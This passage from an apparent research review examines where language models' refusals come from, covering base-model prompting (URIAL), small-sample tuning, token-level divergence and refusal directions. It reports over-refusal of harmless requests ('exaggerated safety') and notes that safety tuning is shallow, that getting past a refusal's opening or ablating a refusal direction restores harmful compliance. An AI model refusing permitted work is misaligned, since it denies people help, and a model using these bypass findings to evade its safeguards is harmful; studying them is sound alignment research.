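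The effect lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference training, both of which included safety examples. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included good examples. The model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI also did better after tuning than the unfiltered one. Similarly, Olmo-1B became easier to steer away from toxicity after pretraining on some 4chan text.

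Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. A model that saw 500 million tokens of them at the end of its base training chose badly in 15.2% of cases after tuning, compared with 13.2% for one that saw ten times as many from the start. Adding the examples also lowered scores on general tests by two to four percentage points. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

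I think the added documents count as explicit correction. They describe other AI systems and don't grade the model's answers, but tuned models wrote them on request, with the good choice specified in advance, so they are demonstrations in the third person. If such stories had already been common on the web, learning from them would have been ordinary pretraining.

The comparison between unfiltered and filtered text is closer to learning without correction. Neither model saw labels or text written specifically to teach it about AI. The filter did involve a judgement, since it removed text about non-human characters only where they were portrayed negatively, but most of what it removed was general discussion. So the drop from 45% to 31% shows that ordinary text affects how a base model acts as an assistant. It doesn't show that either model would refuse to help a burglar, because the questions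 were about an AI's own behaviour, such as deception and gaining power.

### A cleaner test

Researchers could measure what a model learns from ordinary web text by training two base models of the same design on the same number of tokens. One would train only on pages that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release. The date of the crawl matters more than the date on the page, because people edit old pages. The other model would train on the same text with a known share of chatbot transcripts mixed in, such as 0.01% or 1%. If refusals rose steadily with that share, transcripts would be a cause. Any refusals from the model trained without transcripts would have come from older text.

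Training the second model on the 2026 web would be simpler, but the web has changed in many other ways since 2022. Neither corpus should pass through a safety filter. Quality filters also need care, because a classifier that selects educational pages removes most of the abuse too.

Researchers can check the text of open corpora directly. The SafeLM team used the search tool Infini-gram to count harmful phrases in its corpus. The same tool could count "As an AI language model" and find refusals that don't mention AI. Searching for set phrases would miss paraphrases and translations, so somebody would also have to read a sample of the conversations. Outsiders can't run this check on models whose developers don't publish the corpus.

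Both models should then answer harmful requests and equally difficult harmless ones, in several prompt formats and without a description of a polite assistant. The test should also include requests addressed to people in other roles, such as a locksmith or a chemistry teacher. A model that had learned only from transcripts would probably refuse more often as an assistant than as a locksmith.

The experiment would take considerable but not prohibitive computing. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor. Two such runs would be enough for a first answer, and training several smaller models would show whether the difference was larger than the variation between training runs.

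## Steering a base model by prompt alone

A prompt leaves a base model's weights unchanged, yet it can change how often the model helps with a burglary. The model predicts how a document continues, and the prompt is its only evidence about what kind of document that is. If $C$ is the prompt and $d$ is a kind of document, an ideal predictor gives a continuation $x$ the probability

$$p(x \mid C) = \sum_d p(d \mid C)\, p(x \mid d, C).$$

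Suppose a harmful question appears with nothing before it. The model gives an 80% chance that the text comes from a rough forum, where 5% of replies are refusals, and a 20% chance that it comes from a conversation with a professional assistant, where 90% are. It should then refuse 22% of the time. Now suppose a few polite exchanges come before the question. They needn't be about harm, but they are of a kind that is 100 times as common in assistant conversations as on the forum. The chance that the text is an assistant conversation rises to 96%, and the chance of a refusal rises to 87%.

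This is an idealisation, because real models don't keep a list of document types, but it explains why prompting differs from training on the same text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new document, because the training only raised the probability it assigns to such lists.

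### Fourteen polite conversations

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a prompt could move a base model towards being a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or objecting to bad behaviour. The researchers used this text as a prompt for base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

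They measured the toxicity of 25 continuations for each of 1,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, half of which were toxic. Without the conversations, average toxicity rose steadily with model size. With them, it fell for non-toxic half-sentences. For toxic ones, the reduction was larger in bigger models and became clear only at around 12 billion parameters, probably because larger models are better at inferring from the prompt what sort of character they should write as.

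The prompted and unprompted conditions differed in more than the 14 conversations, however. In the prompted condition, the user also asked for a non-toxic way to complete the sentence, and the assistant's reply began by introducing a non-harmful one. The unprompted models were given only the half-sentence to continue. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the assistant's character from that of a direct request. A similar request left GPT-3's toxicity unchanged in the test by Ouyang and colleagues, so the request alone may have had little effect here, though GPT-3 is a different model.

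The prompted models also tended to continue the conversation by inventing a thank-you from the user. These replies lowered the toxicity scores more than the prompt itself did, because they diluted the text that the classifier scored. The researchers blocked them for the main results, but the same error could affect any study that lets a model write both sides of a conversation.

Askell and colleagues also wrote about 50 pairs of answers to test harmlessness. The prompt made models pick the better answer more often, and larger models did so more reliably. In conversation, the researchers noticed that the models often avoided harmful behaviour even though the prompt contained no example of doing so. The models' training text predates ChatGPT, so if a merely polite and accurate character also turns down a dangerous request, the connection must come from what people wrote about such characters.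 But the observation is informal, and choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing one.

But Ganguli and colleagues found in their experiment that the same sort of prompt did little to protect a model against people trying to provoke it.

### Rules and three examples

Two years later, Lin and colleagues tested a much shorter prompt on a wider range of requests. They call the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". The prompt has 1,011 tokens, or 671 words, and stays the same for every question. It opens with a set of rules: the assistant should be helpful and honest, must not write anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and may decline controversial topics. Three sample questions and answers follow:

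- Somebody asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money. The assistant sympathises, says it can't help with that, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft.
- A detective asks how to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The assistant lists lawful techniques and warns against intimidation.
- Somebody asks about renewable energy and gets a numbered list.

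The test set had 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones, half of which came from conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful requests for safety, from 1 (such as dangerous instructions) to 5 (an answer that doesn't entertain the request at all). The table gives the average safety scores.

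| Base model | Bare template | URIAL, three examples | URIAL, eight examples | Tuned version, without URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | – | 5.00 |

If every answer scored either 1 or 5, an average of 4.29 would mean that nearly 18% of answers were highly unsafe, while at an average of 4.97 that share could be at most 1%. The longer prompt added examples about mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety, so part of its advantage probably comes from the extra safety example.

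The models didn't get these scores by refusing everything. Llama-2-7B's helpfulness on ordinary requests rose from 3.05 to 4.22 with three examples. Llama-2-70B reached 4.72, against 4.50 for its tuned version. In one case the tuned version wouldn't suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model with URIAL suggested ten. But the 800 ordinary requests were mostly innocent in wording as well as intent, so they don't test whether URIAL handles questions like the one about killing a Python process.

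The bare template added only the headings "Query" and "Answer" around the request. Llama-2-7B's result of 1.57 is hard to reconcile with the finding by Qi and colleagues that the same base model refused harmful requests. The headings may explain the discrepancy, because they suggest a reference page or a list of exercises, where there is no assistant who might object.

Question-and-answer examples weren't enough either. With examples in a plain style and no rules, Llama-2-7B scored 1.97 for safety. Lin and colleagues also used a search tool to pick examples similar to each request. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) used a similar method, giving a base model about nine retrieved examples per question. In Lin and colleagues' test, the retrieved examples made the answers much more helpful, but safety reached only 2.17. So most of URIAL's gain in safety came from its rules, its refusal about torture,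 or the careful tone of its example answers.

Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 with the rules and only the renewable energy example, so it didn't need a refusal in the prompt to copy. But the rules prohibited harmful or illegal content and allowed it to decline. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that removing URIAL's rules made no clear difference to the quality of ordinary answers. They didn't test safety, where the rules are more likely to matter. To separate the effects of the rules and the refusal, an experiment could run the prompt with and without each, on both harmful and harmless requests.

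### How far to trust the judge

ChatGPT may have scored URIAL too highly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges, argues that those used for safety give too much weight to stylistic markers and treat a refusal as a sign of safety in itself. URIAL's prompt teaches a model to sound like a responsible assistant, so an answer that opens with sympathy and ends with a disclaimer might score well whatever comes in between. Lin and colleagues asked people to check GPT-4's explanations of its judgments, and they approved of 94.1% of them, but it was ChatGPT that scored the answers to harmful requests.

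An independent test supports the main result. Chen, Perin and colleagues ran URIAL on harmful questions from AdvBench in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). The share of harmful answers fell from 66% to 7% in Llama-2-7B and from 80% to 5% in Llama-2-13B, while the tuned versions gave none. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell to zero in both base models. URIAL helped less with other abilities. On school mathematics, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, while its tuned version scored 23.0%.

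Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen answers. The share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B rose from 66% to 84%. A short prompt with rules about harm thus made the model much safer than 1,000 general training examples did. This suggests that a text's content about harm matters more than whether the model is trained on it.

### What the token comparison measures

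Lin and colleagues tried URIAL because they had found that base and tuned models mostly agree on the next token. To measure this, they had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions.

Of the tokens produced by the tuned version of Llama-2-7B, 77.7% were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The other 7.8% were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models usually agreed on tokens that stated facts. For example, in an answer about dog breeds, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

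Disagreements were most common at the start of an answer. Similarly, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) interprets earlier work as showing that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens, which steer the rest.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning is largely superficial. The argument is good for knowledge but much weaker for refusal, because the base model never had to write its own answer. Suppose a tuned model replies to a would-be burglar with a refusal of 50 tokens. Given only the question, the base model would start with "First", and it ranks the tuned model's opening "I cannot" far down. Given those two words, it predicts the other 48 correctly, since few texts give burglary advice after "I cannot". The two models agree on 96% of the tokens, even though the base model would help the burglar if it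 wrote its own answer.

Ranks also don't show how likely a token is. If a base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.05, "Sorry" may well rank second, but the model would still comply nearly every time. Finally, 80% of the test questions were harmless, so the overall figures are weak evidence about refusals.

### Was the ability already there?

URIAL's success is more persuasive than the token comparison, because here the base model wrote its own answers. Three examples can't teach a model what harm is, and the prompt's only refusal concerns torture, while the 200 test requests covered many other subjects. To decline those and still answer ordinary questions, the model had to recognise which requests the prompt's rules applied to, and it can only have learned that in pretraining.

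Chen and colleagues provide different evidence for the same conclusion. They changed only the last step of a base Llama-2 model, the matrix $W_b$ that turns the final hidden state $h$ into a score for each token:

$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\, h.$$

The correction $\Delta W_b$ was trained to bring the base model's predictions as close as possible to those of the tuned version. Everything before the last step was unchanged from pretraining. The corrected models gave no harmful answers on AdvBench and no toxic ones on ToxiGen. They also recovered an average of 58% of tuning's gains in mathematics and 78% of its gains in truthfulness, so they can't have become safe by refusing everything.

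The correction works much like a probe, because it can only use what is easy to read from the hidden state. The base model's states must therefore contain enough information to tell when to refuse. But AdvBench's requests are easy to spot from their vocabulary, so the correction might only be detecting words like "bomb". The tuned model also supplied the right answers for training $\Delta W_b$, so the decision to refuse came from Meta's feedback.

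The same division applies to URIAL. Pretraining supplied the ability to recognize harm and write a polite refusal. The preference for refusing came from the prompt, since Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B averaged about 1.5 out of 5 without the prompt. Pythia refused when given a description of a polite assistant that didn't mention harm, which suggests that some models need less explicit prompting.

### Whether a prompt counts as explicit correction

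Explicit correction, as defined so far, is a training signal. URIAL involves none by that definition, because a prompt doesn't train the model. But its prompt includes rules against unwanted answers and examples of wanted ones. InstructGPT's contractors provided the same kind of information when they wrote demonstrations.

Feedback from other companies' human raters also shaped the 671-word prompt. Lin and colleagues adapted its rules from a prompt for Llama-2-chat and wrote its sample answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They attribute those models' habit of making lists to human raters' preferences.

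We can apply the earlier test for training text to prompts by considering what would change if a prompt's writers changed their minds about what is harmful. The headings "Query" and "Answer" would stay the same, so any refusals a base model gives under them come from the model. URIAL's rules and its answer about torture would change, and the model's behaviour would probably change too. The 14 conversations fall in between, because their writers chose a polite character but left the model to infer what such a character would refuse.

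It matters little whether this information sits in the prompt or in the weights. Askell and colleagues trained a model to predict text without the 14 conversations as the original model did with them. If $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the new one, $C$ the conversations and $X$ ordinary text, the training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

They call this *context distillation*. With no conversations in its prompt, the new model was about as toxic as the prompted one. If distilling URIAL's rules into a model would count as correction, putting the same rules in its prompt should count too. URIAL is best seen as a very small amount of correction, and its success shows how little a well-pretrained model needs.

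A prompt that implies an unscrupulous character can elicit harmful answers as readily as other prompts elicit harmless ones. Self-debiasing relies on this to find the words to avoid. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that methods for giving a model good values would work for bad ones too. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also leave out the URIAL prompt.

### How far examples can replace tuning

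Newer models respond to URIAL in much the same way. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated the test on two model families, Llama 3 and the European EuroLLM, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the safety scores in English.

| Base model | Bare template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
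| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

The differences between URIAL and tuning are not statistically significant in the two larger models, but URIAL falls well short in the small Llama. The smallest models also look safest under the bare template, almost certainly because they answer poorly. EuroLLM 1.7B scored only 1.64 for helpfulness with that template, and 37% of its outputs were unusable because it wrote irrelevant computer code or never stopped.

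Instruction tuning made EuroLLM 1.7B less safe than the base model was without help. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that the EuroLLM models had instruction tuning but no preference training. The small model probably learned to comply without learning when to refuse, as the first instruction-tuned Mistral-7B seems to have done. But the 9B version had no preference training either and scored 5.00, so the lack of it can't be the whole explanation.

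URIAL's protection was less reliable in Spanish. With a translated prompt containing three examples, a Llama model scored 3.69 for safety, while its tuned version scored 4.93. Twelve examples raised the untuned model's score to 4.85. In Basque, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further pretrained on the language scored 4.39 with URIAL and 4.56 after tuning. A prompt can evidently make up for weaker pretraining in a language, but it may need to be longer, and its writer has to check each language separately.

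The gap between prompted base models and tuned models is wider on ordinary requests than Lin and colleagues' results suggest. Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which a judge scores from 1 to 10 the answers to a question and a follow-up. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50, against 8.99 for the tuned version. The base Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.13 with URIAL, and its tuned version scored 8.00. Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study, however, did nearly as well with URIAL as its tuned version.

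Part of URIAL's apparent benefit also came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the opening questions without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This doesn't undermine the safety results in the same way, because Lin and colleagues also used greedy decoding for the bare template.

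More examples help only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in the prompt matched tuning on 5,000. It also reports that performance fell as the prompt grew, while tuning kept improving with more data. A few examples may not be enough for a task with many categories. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B sorted bank customers' questions at close to chance level with up to five examples per category. It was still improving between 50 and 70, but remained well behind the tuned version.

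Base models do better on tasks that draw mainly on knowledge. With one worked example, four of the five base models tested in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) beat their tuned versions on medical calculations. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found that prompted base models outperformed tuned ones on knowledge and using software tools but did worse in longer conversations.

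URIAL is particularly weak in longer conversations. GPT-4's base version scored 7.96 on MT-Bench's opening questions but 5.04 on the follow-ups, where the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so a second question takes the model outside the pattern it is continuing. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. They didn't measure safety on follow-ups, where a person who didn't get the harmful answer the first time would try again.

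## What instruction tuning and human feedback add

With URIAL's 671-word prompt in front of each request, Llama-2-70B was nearly as safe as the version Meta had tuned. If a short prompt can do that, tuning may not teach a model much about harm. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people.

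If tuning only selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, researchers made a model called LIMA by tuning Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the other 250. People who compared LIMA's answers with GPT-4's judged LIMA's to be at least as good in 43% of cases.

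The evidence is strongest for conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each ended after one answer, and in ten test conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed to do what the user wanted. After the researchers added 30 longer conversations, only 1 of 46 replies failed. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to follow a discussion, so the base model must have had most of that ability already.

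### Thirteen refusals in a thousand examples

The evidence on safety is much weaker. Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers wrote responses that fully or partly refused them and explained why. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to provide a celebrity's address but did worse when the intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night, LIMA recommended an allergy drug and explained how to give it.

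With only ten prompts, a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The researchers didn't report how the untuned LLaMA 65B would have answered. The 7-billion-parameter version refused about half of the harmful requests in another test, so the 13 refusals may have added little. They may even have failed to offset the effect of the other 987 examples, since Llama-2-7B became less safe when Chen and colleagues tuned it on the same set.

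Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what "format" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for leaving such terms undefined. It lists three kinds of evidence that people cite in support: tuning works with few examples, tuning works when it changes few of a model's weights, and a good prompt can replace tuning. These don't obviously measure the same thing. The typical tone and wording of a refusal are format, but if "format" also covers deciding which requests to refuse, the hypothesis rules out hardly anything.

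### What a refusal's first words do

The experiments by Qi and colleagues separate the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse, although that wasn't their purpose. On 330 harmful requests, the tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B had harmfulness rates of 0% and 2.1%. The base versions had far higher rates, except when the researchers forced every answer to begin with words of refusal.

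| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The longest opening worked best, probably because an apology alone can still lead anywhere ("I apologize for the delay. First, ...").

But the forced opening takes away the model's most important decision, which is whether to refuse. A base model that has to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" would presumably refuse harmless requests too. The experiment didn't include any, so although it shows that base models can complete a refusal, it doesn't show that they can tell when to refuse.

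The tuned models do know when to start one, and Qi and colleagues measured where in an answer tuning makes the difference. They paired each harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $y$ and compared the two models' predictions at every token. At token number $k$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_k = \sum_w p_{\text{tuned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

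where $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point.

Suppose an answer can open only with "I" or "Sure". The base model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 and "Sure" 0.8, while the tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence between the two models is 1.54. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the base model might give the next harmful word a probability of 0.90 and the tuned model 0.85, with the rest going to one alternative. The divergence is then only about 0.01.

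In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the tuned model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later on, which fits the disagreements that Lin and colleagues found at the start of answers. This early concentration leaves tuned models fragile, because anything that gets a model past its usual opening can bring back much of the base model's behaviour.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models are usually tuned. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model gets no practice at stopping partway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it wrote itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so there is little left to penalise. When the researchers trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, the difference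 from the untuned model extended further into the answer. The pattern therefore comes from the usual training examples, and tuning on different ones can change more of the answer.

A change to the first few tokens may not be trivial. To choose between "I cannot" and "Sure", the tuned model has to use whatever it has computed about the whole request. The divergence shows where tuning changes the answer, but not how much the model had to learn to make that change.

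### Learning refusals without the requests

Tuning a model on refusals without showing it the requests being refused can show how much of its decision to refuse comes from pretraining. An, Kim and Kim (2024) did this with four base models in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, using a method they call *response tuning*. It works like instruction tuning, except that they delete the user's request from every training example, so the model learns only what an assistant's answers look like. At test time, the model receives requests as usual.

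Training on answers worked surprisingly well for ordinary requests. Evaluators found 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable before tuning, and 97% after it trained on the answers from the Alpaca collection. Even training on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendlier tone taught the model to respond appropriately.

For the safety test, An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers. The table gives the average refusal rate on four sets of harmful requests when the ordinary answers came from Alpaca.

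| Base model | Answers only, no refusals | Answers only, 500 refusals | Requests and answers, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

In the middle column, Mistral refused 49% of the harmful requests and 12% of the harmless XSTest questions that look dangerous. A third of its training answers were refusals, so a model that had learned only how often to refuse would have refused about a third of all requests, harmful or not. Mistral had never seen a request paired with a refusal, so it must have inferred which requests the refusals were for.

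The refusals did give the model some help, because they typically named what they were refusing, such as instructions for committing a crime or violence towards animals, so a model could match them to requests by subject. Together, the 500 refusals were in effect a safety policy. But a model must understand both the policy and the requests to apply it to new ones, and that understanding would have to come from pretraining. An and colleagues got a similar result with prompts. They deleted the sample requests from a version of URIAL with four examples, leaving the rules and the answers, and two base models handled ordinary and unsafe requests about as well as before.

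An and colleagues write in their abstract that such models can "recognize and reject unsafe queries", which is true, but the results vary by model. Gemma-2-9B nearly matched ordinary tuning, while Mistral and the smaller Gemma refused only about half as many harmful requests as they did after training with the requests included. An and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Gemmas to size and to the amount of pretraining text (8 trillion tokens for the larger model and 2 trillion for the smaller). Neither factor explains the result for Mistral, which is over three times as large as the smaller Gemma and did hardly any better.

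### A few hundred safety examples

The refusals in that experiment came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which reports how many refusals an ordinary instruction-tuned model needs. The paper took 2,000 questions that people had used to provoke Anthropic's models, turned them into instructions, and used GPT-3.5 to write safe replies, most of them refusals. It then tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples plus between 0 and 2,000 of these safety examples.

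A model trained without any safety examples gave unsafe responses to malicious instructions in 44 of 50 manually reviewed cases. Harmfulness scores began to fall with as few as 100 safety examples. A few hundred, or about 3% of the training set, reduced harmfulness substantially without a measurable loss of general ability. So few examples would probably not have been enough if the model had needed to learn from them what harm is.

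Another comparison in the paper suggests that the model could already recognize harmful content, but that this did not stop it from following harmful instructions. The researchers turned such instructions into questions about the model's opinion. For example, one instruction told the model to write a reason why violence against women is a migrants' issue, and the matching question asked whether it is one. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe answers to the questions, yet it followed the instructions. However, the general training examples contained answers written by an OpenAI model, so some of those opinions may have come from OpenAI's tuning instead of LLaMA's pretraining.

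The safety examples also seem to have taught the model to refuse based partly on a request's grammar, not just its harmfulness. A model tuned on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") followed harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than one tuned on examples phrased as instructions.

### Refusing too much

The same paper describes a drawback, which its researchers call *exaggerated safety*. They gave the models 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, such as one about where to shoot a photo. The model with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were dangerous. The researchers suspect that the training set contained too few harmless requests of this kind. A model that sees "kill" and "shoot" almost only in requests it should refuse can learn to refuse based on those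 words alone.

The wording of the safety examples matters a great deal, as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* reports on base models tuned with 1,024 general and 256 safety examples. The harmful requests in training were always the same, but the answers varied. Some contained a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot ..."), some gave only a reason why the request was harmful, and some did both. In the last row of the table, the reason also named the specific thing the user had asked for.

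| Safety answers in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless XSTest questions answered | Mistral-7B-v0.3: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B-v0.3: harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 2% | 39% | 1% | 49% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% | 5% | 56% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% | 4% | 75% |
| Reason that names the request | 4% | 80% | 6% | 83% |

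Leaving out the stock phrase and naming the request raised the share of harmless questions that Llama answered from 39% to 80%. For example, Llama explained how to blow up a balloon after training on reasons alone, but refused when its training answers also contained stock refusals. Compliance with the harmful AdvBench requests in the table rose by only two percentage points in Llama and five in Mistral. Compliance never exceeded 8% on a second set of harmful requests.

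The researchers argue that because a stock refusal is the same for every request, the model learns to trigger it by surface features that harmful requests share, such as alarming words. Reasons for refusing vary between requests, so the model has to use a request's meaning to predict them. If they are right, clumsy tuning can keep the model from using some of what it learned in pretraining, and better examples let it use more.

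### Tuned does not mean safe

Some tuned models refuse harmless requests, but others comply with many harmful ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. Its base model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, can be tuned to comply less often. After tuning with 256 safety examples that included a stock refusal and a reason, it complied with at most 21% of the requests on any of six harmful test sets.

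An and colleagues tuned four base models on three collections of general examples with no added refusals. The models tuned on requests and answers refused between 13% and 41% of harmful requests, similar to the rates researchers have found in some base models. The fact that a model has had instruction tuning is therefore weak evidence of whether it will refuse.

Human feedback doesn't guarantee safety either, because people may have been judging which answer was safer or more helpful, rather than whether each was safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two standard preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it classed 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. People had chosen the safer of two answers, but often both were harmful. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it classed 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe, since a rejection often meant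 that the answer was less helpful. These percentages depend on one automatic judge, but a model trained on such pairs could still learn to be only slightly less harmful than the alternative, or to avoid cautious answers.

Models don't seem to need preference training to refuse direct harmful requests. Du and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned only on example answers refused 99% of such requests, about as many as Meta's fully tuned version. Human feedback may matter more against people who adapt their attacks to a model's replies. In a red-team experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, but only by one of the two measures.

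### What changes inside the model

Du and colleagues also examined what tuning changes inside a model, and their results test the superficial alignment hypothesis more precisely. To locate factual knowledge, they first ran Llama-3.1-8B on a true statement, such as one that places Paris in France, and saved the model's hidden states. Then they ran it on a false statement, which placed Seattle in France, and swapped in the saved states one at a time, each at a single layer and token. If a swap moved the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", the saved state must have carried some of the relevant knowledge.

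The resulting maps were almost identical before and after tuning, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between those of the base model and Meta's tuned version on each of seven sets of statements. States taken from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned version, but states from the tuned version often failed in the base model. So tuning seems to have added some new ways of representing facts while keeping the old ones.

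The hypothesis therefore holds up well for factual knowledge, but less well for refusal. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each version of Llama and removed it from the hidden states while the model read harmful requests. Removing its own direction from Meta's version cut the refusal rate from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Even in the base model, removing the base model's direction only lowered the refusal rate from 21% to 17%.

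Du and colleagues took the refusal direction from the version that other developers had tuned on example answers and removed it from Meta's version, where refusals fell from 98% to 36%. The two groups had tuned the same base model separately, on different data, yet arrived at directions that partly do the same job, while the base model's own direction does not. Tuning may build a refusal mechanism that the base model has only in a rudimentary form. That would fit *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, which found words of refusal in the middle layers of tuned models but not of base models.

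Alternatively, both groups may have connected refusal to something the base model already represented, such as the harmfulness of a request. Harmfulness may make up only a small part of the base model's refusal direction, which also picks up differences in topic and style. The removal experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Connecting recognition to refusal, or drawing the line

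Tuning may therefore only teach the model to refuse requests it already recognized as harmful, or it may also teach the model where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests lies.

The first account makes a prediction that existing data can test. Suppose a model learns during pretraining to give every request a harm score, and tuning only sets the score above which it refuses. "How do I kill a person?" might score 0.9 and "How do I kill a Python process?" 0.4. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 can add refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, but it can't remove any. So if two models are tuned from the same base, one can't refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones than the other.

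An and colleagues' results do not follow this rule. The table shows how often models refused XSTest questions after training on 1,000 general answers from the Dolly collection and 500 refusals, with and without the requests.

| Base model | Unsafe refused, trained with requests | Unsafe refused, answers only | Harmless refused, trained with requests | Harmless refused, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
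| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 76% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 81% | 19% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 79% | 16% | 31% |

Training with the requests made all four models better at separating unsafe questions from harmless ones. Mistral refused 29 percentage points more of the unsafe questions without refusing more of the harmless ones. Setting a cut-off on a fixed score can't improve the separation, so the models must have learned something from the requests about which questions to refuse.

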